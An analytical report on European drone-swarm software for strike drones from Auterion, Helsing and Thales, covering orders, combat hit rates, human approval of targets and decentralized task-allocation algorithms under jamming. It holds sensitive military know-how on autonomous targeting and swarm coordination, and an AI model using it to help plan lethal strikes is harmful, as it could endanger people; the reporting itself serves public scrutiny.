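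In September 2025 Auterion was sending more than 33,000 Skynode computers to Ukraine and expected worldwide deliveries to pass 50,000 within six months. Militarnyi reported that all 50,000 were going to Ukraine, which seems to be a misreading. Auterion's product page now lists more than 50,000 in service. These figures are all for computers that could run Nemyx, not drones that have flown in a swarm.

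The main benefit for buyers is being able to change drone suppliers without replacing everything else. Auterion extended this idea to hardware in October 2026 with a launcher that holds interceptors, FPV drones and loitering munitions, which wait or search over an area and destroy themselves when they attack. According to CPM Defence Network's *Auterion Nemyx* (2026), the launcher accepts products from Rheinmetall, SkyFall, DeltaQuad and others. If one company stops deliveries or raises its prices, an army can load another's drones into the same tubes. A person assigns each target, and the software then launches one drone or a swarm.

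### One fault in every drone

Drones that run the same software also share its faults. Suppose an army has equal numbers of five types of drone, each with its own software, and each program has a 2 percent chance of failing completely on a given day. If the failures are independent, the army loses the use of 2 percent of its drones on average, and the chance that all five types fail on the same day is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. With one shared program, the average loss is still 2 percent, but all the drones fail together, on average one day in 50.

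A program with many users may well have fewer faults, because users find them sooner. Even if that halved the risk, the army would lose its whole fleet on one day in 100. An enemy also gains more from finding a weakness in software that every drone carries.

Auterion's launcher sends software updates to stored drones without anyone opening the tubes. This would speed up a software fix, but a faulty update would spread just as quickly. An army could reduce this risk by updating only part of its fleet at first, although drones running different versions might coordinate less well.

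### When the video link fails

FPV pilots steer by live video, which they tend to lose as the drone nears its target. Jammers often stand close to likely targets, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. A drone that loses its link 300 metres from the target at 30 metres per second still has ten seconds to fly. A vehicle moving at 5 metres per second covers 50 metres in that time, so a drone that only holds its last course will miss it.

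The drone's own camera guides it through those last seconds. The operator marks an object in the picture, onboard software follows it from one image to the next, and the drone steers towards it. This works without the video link or satellite navigation. It can fail in smoke or when a similar object passes close by. It also can't correct the operator's mistakes, so if the operator marks an inflatable tank, the drone will follow it as readily as a real one.

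In an interview with McElroy in *Ukraine’s drone war ignites European production drive*, Meier treated the choice of target as a separate matter and left it to a person.

The company's advertising is harder to reconcile with that division. Meier said when he launched Nemyx that it "rapidly identifies, prioritizes, and neutralizes multiple threats". Identifying objects is target recognition, but ranking them comes close to target selection. Both statements can be true if the software proposes an order of attack and a person approves it. However, operators marked the targets themselves in the Hawaii and Maryland tests, so Auterion has yet to document a test in which the software ranked targets for a person to approve.

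### The agreement with Airlogix

In these tests, only seconds or minutes passed between a person's decision and the strike. That gap could grow to hours with the drones Auterion now builds with Airlogix, a Ukrainian manufacturer that has worked on military drones since 2022. Auterion (2026) announced the joint venture on 13 February 2026 at the Munich Security Conference. In April, Germany signed an agreement with Ukraine that allowed the venture to carry out its first production contract. According to Auterion (2026), Airlogix provides the aircraft and Auterion the software, and the factories are in Germany but operate under Ukrainian export permissions. The first contract covers drones for Ukraine only, though the German armed forces could later buy from the same production line.

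Production near Munich had begun by 3 September. *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (dpa, 2026) reported an order for more than 5,000 drones, due by mid-2027, and cited industry sources for a value of about €300 million. *Airlogix and Auterion bag $300M AI-guided heavy strike drone deal* (Lunden, 2026) gave the value as $300 million. If the euro figure is right, each drone costs at most about €60,000, including any factory set-up costs the order covers. In February, McElroy had reported a plan for 30,000 drones, which is close to the number of Skynode kits Auterion had sent to Ukraine by then, so the two figures may have been confused.

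The venture makes two models, the medium-range Seth-X and the larger Anubis. The longer-range model can fly up to 1,500 kilometres. An Auterion representative told Rozouvan (2026, *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability*) that both will be able to use Nemyx. Germany has therefore paid for drones that could form swarms, though Ukraine may not use them that way.

The companies told Lunden that "a human operator designates every target" and that the software then carries out the attack. A 1,500-kilometre flight would take ten hours at an assumed 150 kilometres per hour, and the operator would need a satellite link, which an enemy can jam, to see anything on the way. For many missions at that range, a person will probably have to choose the target before launch instead of marking it on live video. This is reasonable for a fuel depot, but a vehicle may have left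 and civilians may have arrived by the time the drone gets there.

Auterion has since begun to repeat the model with a second Ukrainian partner, SkyFall. On 20 November the two companies agreed to set up a joint venture for Shrike strike drones in Germany, according to hartpunkt's *Auterion und SkyFall wollen Shrike-Strike-Drohnen nun auch in Deutschland fertigen* (2026).

### Whether Auterion is a European company

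Journalists do not agree on Auterion's nationality. Reuters calls it "U.S.-based", dpa calls it German-American, and Lunden writes "German/Swiss/US". Meier, a German, founded it in Switzerland. In 2024 the company moved its headquarters from California to Arlington, Virginia. It said one reason was to be closer to its customers, and cited heavy Pentagon investment in autonomous systems (Auterion, 2024). Its European hub is in Munich.

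Auterion's ownership is also mixed. The investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners led a $130 million funding round in September 2025 (McNabb, 2025, *Auterion Secures $130 Million Series B to Scale Defense Software*). Two months later Rheinmetall, Germany's largest defence company, bought a stake that Meier called "significant". Inverardi and Murray of Reuters reported that it was not a blocking minority, so Rheinmetall cannot veto major decisions by its vote alone.

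Auterion is best described as an American-based company with European roots and German production. A government that wants factories and jobs at home can regard the Airlogix drones as being as German as most weapons made in Germany. But relying on Auterion may concern a government that worries about depending on Washington, because American authorities have more power over a company with its headquarters in Virginia than over one based wholly in Europe. It is unclear whether the Times counted Auterion among its six European firms.

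### The case for open swarm software

Dependence on a software supplier would be a problem even if that supplier were entirely European. In a 2026 RUSI commentary, *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications*, Linus Terhorst favours open systems, which accept drones from many makers, over closed ones, in which drones and software form one tightly integrated product.

Terhorst's most persuasive argument for open software is that it would help expand drone production in wartime. Most European armed forces buy only enough cheap drones for training, and sometimes fewer, so manufacturers cannot afford to keep large factories running. Many of these drones are simple enough for makers of civilian goods to produce in a crisis, but those companies could switch quickly only if they had access to the software's interfaces and the armed forces were used to connecting products from many suppliers.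 Terhorst also expects open software to help allies combine their drones and to let small companies specialise, since a start-up with a good aircraft would not have to write its own swarm software.

There are several objections, most of which Terhorst raises himself:

- A company that designs drones and software together can tune them to each other and may get better performance.
- Allied drones may exchange data without trouble and still disagree about what it means, for example when one nation's software classifies an object as a tank and another's does not.
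- An army that gives one company a long contract for the common software may become dependent on it, and the company then has less reason to improve its product.

Governments can try to prevent that dependence by owning the software. Britain has kept the intellectual property in some naval-style combat management systems and reopens contracts to competition from time to time. Terhorst doubts that this would work well for swarms, because ministries often lack the engineers to keep up with rapid development, and research budgets are the easiest for them to cut. He would rather governments let companies own their software but require standard interfaces and hold new competitions regularly.

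This proposal is sensible, but its value depends on which parts the interfaces let a buyer replace. Terhorst names Auterion as a supplier of relatively mature software for the open approach. An army with Nemyx can change its drones, but changing the swarm software is harder and becomes more expensive with every drone that relies on AuterionOS. A new competition would have little effect if only the current supplier could realistically win it.

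The US Air Force has tried to separate software from aircraft more fully in its programme for unmanned combat aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, RTX Collins supplied mission software for a General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI supplied it for an Anduril aircraft, both within a common architecture. But the two companies' software flew on different aircraft, and running both on the same aircraft would better test whether a buyer can exchange them.

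Auterion has announced an integration of AuterionOS with HYDRIS. *Project Q unveils open source defence integration platform HYDRIS* (Page, 2026) describes HYDRIS as an open-source platform for connecting drones, sensors and command systems from different suppliers. This integration does not by itself let a competitor's program replace Nemyx. Before signing a contract, a defence ministry could test whether a rival's program could replace it by asking the rival company to run the same exercise with the same drones.

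## Helsing: strike drones and the link to headquarters

Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, makes both a strike drone and the software that directs it. This is close to what Terhorst calls a closed system, although Helsing also offers interfaces for other makers' equipment. Helsing (2024) presented the drone, the HX-2, in December 2024 and promised that one operator could control several of them as a swarm. Ukraine has since received thousands of Helsing's strike drones, but the published accounts of their tests and missions describe drones attacking one at a time.

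### The drone and its software

The HX-2 is a loitering munition with four electric motors and X-shaped wings. It weighs 12 kilograms, including a 4-kilogram payload, and flies up to 100 kilometres at more than 200 kilometres per hour, according to Fiorenza, in *Ukraine conflict*. A flight at full range takes about half an hour. A tank that leaves at 20 kilometres per hour when the drone launches could be 10 kilometres away when the drone arrives, so the drone must be able to search for its target.

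Helsing trained the software largely in simulation. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, reprinted from hartpunkt, covers a press briefing where co-founder Niklas Köhler explained the method. Helsing destroyed an average of 30 drones a week for about two years, or roughly 3,000 in all, and used the data to make its simulator more realistic. Airbus and Quantum Systems reported nothing comparable for KITU 2. But Helsing used its flights to train the software to do the work of one skilled pilot, which is a different problem from dividing a task among several drones.

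Köhler considers the last three seconds decisive. At 200 kilometres per hour the drone covers about 165 metres in that time, and it flies faster in a dive. The wind near the ground differs from the wind higher up, the target may move, and there is no time to correct a mistake. If the crew of the target vehicle sets off smoke, the drone can lose sight of the vehicle and miss. Köhler wants future versions to wait for the smoke to clear or approach from another angle.

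Altra, Helsing's second product, connects the HX-2 with reconnaissance drones, observers and artillery. According to Helsing's product page, *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform*, the software combines reports into one picture, recommends which weapon should attack which target, and lets an operator time several attacks to arrive at the same time.

On 10 September 2025, at the DSEI arms fair in London, Helsing agreed with the Danish company Systematic to connect Altra to SitaWare, Systematic's command-and-control software. Fifty armed forces, 19 of them European, use SitaWare, according to Howe (2025) in *DSEI UK 2025*. The agreement gives Helsing a route into headquarters that already have the software. Helsing promised that SitaWare's users would be "instantly 'drone ready'", but they would still have to buy Altra and the drones and train people to use them. Helsing's co-chief executive,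 Gundbert Scherf, told Breaking Defense that the two companies were already working together on the British Army's ASGARD project and in "a couple" of other countries (*Helsing, Systematic partner on AI enabled swarm capabilities for European recon strikes*, 2025).

### One task from sensor to strike

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a tank 60 kilometres from the nearest HX-2. The companies described parts of what happens next to Howe, to UAS Vision's source and to Rozouvan (2025), in *DSEI 2025*. Put together, their descriptions give this sequence:

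| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor reports | AI on the reconnaissance drone examines the images during the flight | Observers can add their own reports |
| Classification | Target recognition labels the object as a tank and Altra records its position | An operator can check the image |
| Headquarters sees it | SitaWare shows the tank on a map with friendly and enemy forces | Staff draw up the target list and keep the airspace clear |
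| Approval | SitaWare offers decision support | Someone at headquarters orders the strike |
| Assignment | Altra recommends a weapon and plans the mission | An operator uploads the mission and orders the launch |
| Search | The HX-2 flies to the area and looks for an object that fits the report | The operator waits |
| Confirmation | The HX-2 presents the object it has found | The operator confirms that it is the right target |
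| Attack | The HX-2 steers itself into the target | The companies describe no further human step |
| The result returns | SitaWare receives data for a damage assessment | Staff decide whether to attack again |

In this sequence, people decide whether to use force twice, first at headquarters and then at the drone's ground station. The companies have not specified how senior the person at headquarters must be, or whether that person sees the original image or only a symbol on a map. The decision at the ground station matters more for avoiding mistakes, because the drone may have found a different vehicle from the one in the report.

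Helsing uses the terms for human control loosely. In the UAS Vision account, it calls the HX-2 a weapon with an operator "on the loop". According to *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026), its representatives stressed "human in the loop" control at a trade fair in February 2026. The procedure in the table puts a human in the loop, because the drone waits for a person to confirm the target.

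Helsing's descriptions do not make clear what the drone does if jamming cuts the link before that confirmation. Janes interpreted the company's claim of immunity to electronic warfare to mean that an HX-2 without a link could still search for, identify and engage targets. That same week, Helsing promised "full human control and oversight". Both can be true if the link fails after the operator has confirmed the target. If it fails earlier, the drone must either abandon the attack or carry it out without approval.

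Ukraine appears to have changed its practice on the HX-2's automatic target recognition. Fiorenza reported that in July 2025 Helsing's head of sales, Simon Brünjes, told journalists that Ukraine would not use the feature, to avoid hitting civilian places such as kindergartens. By spring 2026 a Ukrainian crew was using it. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), the crew's commander, call sign Black, says the HX-2 can identify targets independently and continues on its own once the pilot has confirmed one. Brünjes may have meant only that Ukraine would not let the drone attack without a pilot's confirmation.

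The companies advertise the chain mainly for its speed. Maxwell Adams of Helsing told Rozouvan that it was "10 times faster" than present practice, by which he meant one operator flying one drone and reviewing the images after the mission. Much of that gain would come from sending the images during the flight, which requires a working radio link but no swarm and little AI. Barone found the similar claim of a "10x force multiplier" hard to verify from open sources.

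A Systematic spokesperson told Howe that the system could deliver a decision in three to six seconds, depending on the user. In the tank example, the drone would need 18 minutes to reach the target, so cutting the decision from one minute to five seconds would shorten the whole attack by only about 5 percent. Faster decisions help more with artillery, whose shells arrive much sooner, or when one person has to deal with many targets, but a person who approves a target in three seconds has had very little time to examine it.

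The last stage is harder than the companies' announcements suggest, because an HX-2 destroys itself and cannot film the damage. Black also said that the drone could not detect whether another weapon had already destroyed its target. When the same crew later hit a truck, a separate reconnaissance drone recorded the strike. An army that wants the full chain therefore has to keep a second aircraft in the area, and an enemy can jam that aircraft's link.

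### Orders, deliveries and the factory

In July 2026 The New York Times gained rare access to the factory in southern Germany where Helsing makes the HX-2. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал summarised the visit in *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України* (2026). About 100 people worked there, many of them from the car industry. The building was unmarked, and most of its other tenants did not know what Helsing was making. Company representatives said they could dismantle the plant and move it within a day. One HX-2 cost about €17,500.

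The visit gave no figure for output. Other reports and statements provide some numbers, though they do not always distinguish the HX-2 from the HF-1, an earlier and simpler drone that Helsing developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer:

- In 2024 Helsing agreed to supply 4,000 drones to Ukraine. DW describes them all as HF-1s, whereas BB.LV's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026) describes a mix of both models.
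- In early 2025 Helsing announced that it would supply 6,000 HX-2s as well.
- By July 2025 it had delivered a couple of thousand HF-1s, while the HX-2 was still going through qualification in Ukraine.
- In January 2026 BB.LV reported that half of the 4,000 drones had arrived. In a statement that month, Helsing (2026) put deliveries at "several hundred drones per month".
- In November 2026 Germany's firm orders covered only the drones needed for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

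24 Канал dates the first HX-2 deliveries to late 2024, but the drone was still undergoing qualification the following summer. The drones delivered in 2024 were probably HF-1s, or HX-2s for testing.

At 300 drones a month, Helsing would need 20 months to deliver 6,000. If the factory's 100 workers produced all 300, each drone would take about a week of one person's labour, which suggests that they mainly assemble parts made elsewhere. Helsing says that it has expanded its capacity, and in December 2024 it was also planning production in Britain. In October 2026, 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* reported that demand for the HX-2 was rising and that Ukrainians still doubted the company could make enough.

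Helsing announced in December 2024 that it was already producing the HX-2, seven months before it expected to complete qualification for Ukraine and more than a year before Germany ordered any for its own army. Starting production early lets a company deliver sooner and learn from soldiers while it can still change the design, but it also means that soldiers receive drones with undiscovered faults.

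### The record in Ukraine

Bloomberg reported such faults on 19 January 2026, citing an internal German military presentation and conversations with five people in Germany and Ukraine. The Defense Post reports that some HX-2s failed to take off in testing. Some also lacked the AI components needed to navigate in flight, find targets by camera and guide the final approach. Near the front, jamming cut the drones' links with their operators. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), these setbacks reduced demand, and Germany did not plan to pay for more until Ukraine showed interest.

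Helsing delivered HX-2s without the guidance software that was supposed to set them apart. Without it, the HX-2 is a fast drone that a person has to fly by video, so the early failures show little about how good the AI is.

The German newspaper Die Welt then obtained a hit rate for the HX-2. Militarnyi's *WELT* describes a Ukrainian document, submitted to the German Defence Ministry, in which the drone hit its target in five of 14 cases. The newspaper attributed the misses partly to Russian air defences but mostly to the system itself, including unstable video, limited ability to find targets and rigid touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres.

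Helsing rejected much of this. It said it did not know of the German presentation and denied that the HX-2 often failed at take-off. It also said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the drone, and that the unit that had tested it at the front had asked for over 1,000 more. Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for use at the front and listed it in a central ordering system. Helsing also pointed to military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, where it said the drone had hit its targets every time or nearly every time.

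DW's reporter watched a mission near Pokrovsk during a test deployment in March 2026. The drone's motor did not start on the catapult, and the drone took off only on the second attempt, after a problem with its connection to the ground station. Clouds then made navigation difficult, and the crew broke off the flight. The drone hit the truck on its next mission, in better weather, but the reporter was not present. The soldiers mentioned other shortcomings that they did not want to make public, but the unit's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, said he would keep working with the drone. He said the HF-1 had also started badly but, after improvements, hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk.

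The available results come from very different conditions:

| Where | Result | Who supplied it | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, before the reports of early 2026 | 36 percent hits | Ukrainian document, via Die Welt | 14 |
| Germany, Britain and Kenya, by January 2026 | At or near 100 percent hits | Helsing | Not published |
| Ukraine, reported in July 2026 | About 70 percent of missions successful | Helsing | Not published |
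| Portugal, September and October 2026 | 100 percent "strike rate" | Helsing | Not published |
| Meppen in Germany, November 2026 | Passed | German procurement office | Not published |

Five hits in 14 attacks is a small sample, compatible with a true hit rate anywhere between about 16 and 61 percent. The result is harder to reconcile with Helsing's later figure of 70 percent, because a drone with that hit rate would score five or fewer hits in 14 attacks less than 1 percent of the time. Either the HX-2 improved considerably in the first half of 2026 or the two figures measure different things.

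The second possibility is serious because "hit rate" has no fixed meaning. For example, an army might prepare 100 drones, of which 80 take off, 60 reach the target area with a working link, and 48 hit. The hit rate is then 48 percent of the drones prepared, 60 percent of those that took off, and 80 percent of those that reached the target area with a working link. A company can truthfully publish the 80 percent figure even when soldiers see only 48 percent of the drones they carry to the front hit their targets.

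Later evidence is more favourable. In October 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cited an industry source who said Ukraine had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in a year. The source said Ukrainian units valued the drone because it does not need Starlink, the satellite internet service that Russia jams around Donetsk. The mission total seems to conflict with Helsing's statement to DW, published in July, that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. Both could be accurate if most of the missions took place in the summer and autumn.

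The Portuguese figure comes from three weeks of testing with the Portuguese Armed Forces, organised by the European Defence Agency. A Helsing representative said the drones attacked moving targets while jammers blocked satellite navigation all the way to the target. This was a demanding test of navigation, but the representative did not mention jamming of the link to the operator, the problem soldiers had reported from the front.

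At Meppen, the German armed forces fired HX-2s with live warheads at a tank. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, notes that the procurement office disclosed neither the number of shots nor the success rate. The trial covered only the final approach and the warhead's effect, and the drone has not yet completed qualification. Germany plans to equip its brigade in Lithuania with the HX-2 from 2027. Later in the month of the Meppen trial, the German army chief watched Helsing's drones hit tanks at Lithuania's Rūdninkai range, as Mukhina (2026) reported in *German army chief watches drones from Helsing company*.

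### What swarm control would add

Helsing has therefore delivered individual strike drones in quantity, and soldiers have used them in combat. There is much less evidence for swarm control. Helsing announced it in December 2024, lists it among Altra's functions and made it the main theme of the agreement with Systematic. At the trade fair in February 2026, Helsing showed a simulator that trains HX-2 operators in scenarios that can include several drones at once. The HX-2s do not appear to have divided targets among themselves in the tests in Portugal and Germany or on the missions near Pokrovsk.

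Adams's explanation suggests a fairly centralised design. Altra generates a plan for the swarm, teams on the ground prepare and launch the drones, and the drones carry out the plan while sending back what they see. One operator could direct many drones this way, which would meet the loose definition of a swarm. Helsing's definition also requires the drones to communicate and synchronise with each other during the mission, and nobody outside the company has described HX-2s doing so.

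Cooperation would be most valuable if the drones often miss. At a hit rate of 36 percent, an army that sends all its drones at once needs six to have a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. Six drones cost €105,000 at €17,500 each. If the army sent them one after another and stopped at the first hit, it would use fewer than three on average. At a hit rate of 70 percent, two drones sent at once would be enough.

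These figures assume that each drone succeeds or fails independently, but jamming would affect the whole group together. Stopping at the first hit also requires the system to recognise that the target is out of action. As of spring 2026 the HX-2 could not do that, so a swarm would have to rely on other drones or on people watching their video. Helsing says it has designed an electronic attack drone to fly with its strike drones in autonomous swarms (Rugamer and Plucinska, 2026, *As Europe rearms, ‘wingman’ aircraft take center stage*). Such a drone might disrupt enemy sensors and communications, but the swarm would have to coordinate one more member.

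### Underwater and in the air

Helsing is applying the same combination of onboard AI and human supervision to larger machines. The SG-1 Fathom is an underwater drone that listens for ships and submarines for up to three months. Helsing told Gosselin-Malo (2025, *AI company Helsing unveils swarming underwater surveillance drones*) that the drone's software, Lura, can distinguish between individual vessels of the same class by their sound. The company demonstrated the system at Portsmouth in May 2025. It calls the system capable of swarming because a navy could deploy hundreds of the drones at once, but that definition would cover any large group of sensors. Radio barely travels through seawater, so constant coordination between submerged drones is much harder than in the air.

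The CA-1 Europa is an unmanned combat jet designed to attack ground targets. Helsing's AI pilot, Centaur, is to fly it, and the sensor maker Hensoldt is supplying a system that warns of approaching missiles, according to *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026). Janes reported that operators would plan and watch its missions through a separate control system. In September 2026 Helsing announced that Centaur had beaten human pilots several times in simulated air combat. The aircraft had not yet flown, and ntv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026) dates its first test flight to 2027.

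## Thales: seven drones under one operator

The French defence company Thales started by working on cooperation between drones, whereas Helsing has delivered strike drones in quantity, with little evidence so far that they cooperate. Thales flew a first version of its swarm software in 2024 and began trials of a successor, SwarmMaster, in 2026, but has not yet put a swarm into service.

### From COHESION to SwarmMaster

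The first version was a demonstrator called COHESION. Thales flew it on 16 October 2024, during a day of front-line drone swarm demonstrations at Brétigny, south of Paris. In a statement published in EDR Magazine's *Thales demonstrates its capacity to deploy drone swarms* (2024), the company described the flights as the first of their kind but did not give the number or type of drones.

COHESION's main feature was adjustable autonomy, which let the operator give the drones more freedom in one phase of a mission and less in another. Thales said the drones were also capable of sharing target information, prioritising missions and "analysing enemy intent". It described no test of the last ability. Such a test would need an opponent whose real intentions the testers knew.

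Cécilia Aguero, who directs drone systems at Thales, announced at the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2026 that flight trials of SwarmMaster had begun. According to Wall in *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*, the first use case is a swarm of seven quadcopters under one operator, and the number could later rise. It is unclear from this description whether all seven have flown together yet. The French military is already taking part in experiments, and Thales wants to sell the first version from 2027.

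The company's product page, Thales' *SwarmMaster Droneteaming*, promises considerably more than the trials have shown:

| | COHESION, October 2024 | SwarmMaster trials, June 2026 | What Thales advertises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones per operator | Not published | Seven in the first use case | "A maximum number" |
| Drone types | Not published | Quadcopters | Any type, including fixed-wing |
| Missions | No details published | No details published | Reconnaissance, attack, both together, electronic warfare |
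| Loss of the operator's link | Claimed to be tolerable, with no measurements | No result published | Link needed only part of the time |
| Loss of a drone | No result published | No result published | Swarm reorganises itself in real time |

Thales says its Noctua and Grizzly reconnaissance drones and its Toutatis loitering munition are ready for swarm operations. Aguero described a mixed swarm in which some drones search for targets, Thales's AI helps to recognise them, and loitering munitions attack them. The quadcopter trials are only a first step towards such a swarm. A quadcopter can hover while it waits for a reply from a nearby drone, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving forward, so the software must plan its turns and allow for the distance it covers while waiting.

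### The two bottlenecks

Thales says ordinary drones are limited because each needs its own operator and a secure radio link for the whole mission. Every additional drone therefore requires another pilot and more radio spectrum.

Letting the drones make decisions on board relieves both problems. The operator gives the group an area and a task, and the drones work out their own routes, so nobody has to send steering commands several times a second. The drones can also send far less data. If live video from one drone takes 2 megabits per second, and a report of its position and task takes 800 bits once a second, seven drones would need 14 megabits per second to send video but only 5,600 bits per second to send reports, which is 2,500 times less.

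A drone that flies itself can keep radio silence for several minutes and report when the link returns. Thales says this protects the operator, presumably because an enemy can locate a radio transmitter and fire on it.

But the drones now need links with one another, and an enemy can jam those too. These links are usually shorter than the one to the operator, so their signals arrive stronger and are harder to jam, but a swarm near a powerful jammer may still split into groups that cannot communicate with each other.

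An intermittent link also makes strikes harder to control. According to Thales, the operator of a Toutatis must approve each attack and can change or abort the mission at any time, but the operator can't do any of this when the link is down. Adjustable autonomy therefore helps most while the drones are flying to an area and searching it.

### Dividing a search by bidding

Thales describes SwarmMaster's coordination as decentralised, with software "agents" on the drones, but has not published how the agents divide up the work. The agents may use learned behaviour, as Airbus and Quantum Systems tried in simulation, or rules written by engineers. In the textbook rule-based method, the drones bid for tasks and agree among themselves which drone takes each one, without a central auctioneer.

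Choi, Brunet and How published a well-known version in 2009, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, and engineers still cite it in work such as *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (2026). It has three phases, which *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) sets out in adapting the method to constellations of observing spacecraft:

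1. Each machine builds a list of tasks, called a bundle. It keeps adding the task that suits it best, but only where it can beat the bids it has heard from others.
2. It sends its bids to the other machines.
3. The machines compare bids. The best bid for each task wins, and the losers remove that task from their lists. They then return to the first phase and continue until the lists stop changing.

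The lists matter because doing one task can change how much effort another takes. A drone already flying to one square can search the next with little extra flying. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) explains that the basic auction algorithm finds the best division when the cost of two tasks is the sum of their separate costs, but can produce arbitrarily bad results otherwise.

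Suppose seven drones, A to G, have to search 21 squares. Searching a square takes one time unit, and flying between squares takes negligible time. Each drone searches three squares, so they finish after three time units.

If drone G crashes at the start, the others stop receiving its reports, treat it as lost and bid for its squares, 19, 20 and 21. Each drone bids the time at which it would finish the extra square, plus 0.1 for every square of distance between that square and the last place on its list. The lowest bid wins, and the distance only breaks ties. F's list ends one square from square 19, E's ends two away and D's three. Squares 20 and 21 are one and two squares further on. A, B and C are too far away to win any of the three.

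| Square | D's bid | E's bid | F's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 | F |
| 20 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.1 | E |
| 21 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | D |

F is close to square 20 but does not win it, because it has already taken square 19 and could not finish a second extra square until the fifth time unit. Bidding therefore spreads the work without anyone giving an order. D, E and F now search four squares each, and A, B and C search three each, for a total of 21.

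Losing one of its seven drones lengthens the swarm's search by a third, from three time units to four, because each drone has to search whole squares. The search would take five units with five drones and six with four. If the remaining drones had kept to their original lists, they would have finished in three units but left G's three squares unsearched.

### When messages do not arrive

The auction works this well only if every drone hears every bid. If the radio network loses a quarter of messages at random, a bid that F sends once reaches all five other survivors only about 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵). F can repeat the bid, but that takes time and radio capacity, and doesn't help while a jammer blocks all messages.

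Missing bids can cause errors such as duplicate searches. If drone E never receives drone F's bid for square 19, both may search it. This wastes effort but doesn't necessarily delay the search, since six drones can cover 24 squares in four time units and only 21 need covering.

A gap, where no drone searches a square, is more serious. Suppose E claims square 19 with a better bid and later gives it up, but F does not receive the second message. F still lists the square as E's, so neither drone searches it. A commander could then see the square marked as taken on the map and assume that it is clear. The drones could reduce this risk by counting a square as finished only when one of them reports having searched it, and by bidding again for any square whose report is overdue.

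To measure how much such errors matter, Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, compared six methods in simulation. Four robots had to visit ten known targets on a grid. In one part of the study, the robots had to agree on a complete plan before moving and then keep it unchanged over a series of further checks. The results below are for 100 attempts with each method:

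| Method | Stable plans, no messages lost | Stable plans, half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding for lists of tasks (ACBBA) | 98 | 9 |
| Comparing how much each task adds to a route (PI) | 70 | 3 |
| Evolving whole team plans by trial and selection (DGA) | 100 | 4 |
| Predicting what teammates will do, then comparing plans (HIPC) | 100 | 100 |
| Each robot calculating the same team plan alone (DMCHBA) | 100 | 100 |

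With half the messages lost, the bidding method reached a complete plan without conflicts in 35 attempts, but in most of those the plan did not stay complete and free of conflicts. One late message can reopen several decisions, because a robot that loses a task in this method also gives up every later task on its list. It had valued those later tasks on the assumption that it would do the lost one first.

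The perfect score in the last row came under favourable conditions. Every robot had all the targets and starting positions in advance, and this method sent no planning messages that the network could lose. When the robots were moving and had to report their progress over unreliable links, the same method averaged about 1.7 duplicate visits per ten-target mission. Real drones searching for a hidden vehicle would start with less shared information, and their plans could conflict in more ways.

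Lost messages did less damage in the complete missions, where robots could correct their plans as they went. With the best method for finishing quickly, losing 40 percent of messages lengthened the longest route by about 11 percent, from 21.9 to 24.4 steps. However, the simulator never dropped the messages that prevent collisions. A battlefield jammer would disrupt those too, and a swarm that slowed down to avoid collisions would lose more time than these figures suggest.

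The length of each robot's task list also matters. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) tested limits from one to 12 tasks. With perfect links, the bidding method covered the least total distance when robots could list up to 12. When the network lost a quarter of messages, the best limit fell to two. Keeping the limit at 12 made the total distance 14.4 percent longer and the busiest robot's route 30 percent longer, probably because long lists leave more out-of-date claims in place when messages are lost. The tests used four identical robots and fixed targets, so they do not establish the right limit for seven quadcopters. They suggest, however, that a swarm tuned in good radio conditions may perform poorly under jamming.

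Agreement also takes time. In the spacecraft study, waiting for the auction to settle completely would have left too little computing time for the scheduling that followed. One alternative is to require less agreement. Mendoza, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints*, simulated up to 100 delivery drones, each of which chose the task that would add most to the result, based on the information it had. Even with sparse communication, the drones completed about as many deliveries as they did under competing methods, with less computing. A military swarm may need stricter agreement, because failing to search a square with a missile launcher in it is worse than delivering a parcel late.

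Thales has published nothing comparable for SwarmMaster. An informative trial would remove one of the seven quadcopters during jamming, then measure how many squares the others missed or searched twice and how long they took to detect the loss.

### France's plans for 2027

In December 2025, C4ISRNET's *France is two years from fielding drone swarms in its armed forces* reported that Colonel Philippe Bignon of the army's Future Combat Laboratory expected the first swarms within two years and wider use within five. Eric Lenseigne, the Thales vice president for drone warfare, also gave two years and said that almost all the necessary technology existed. Lenseigne has a product to sell, but Bignon's estimate does not depend on selling it. Bignon expected packs of five to ten drones before swarms of thousands, and the seven in Thales's trials fall within that range.

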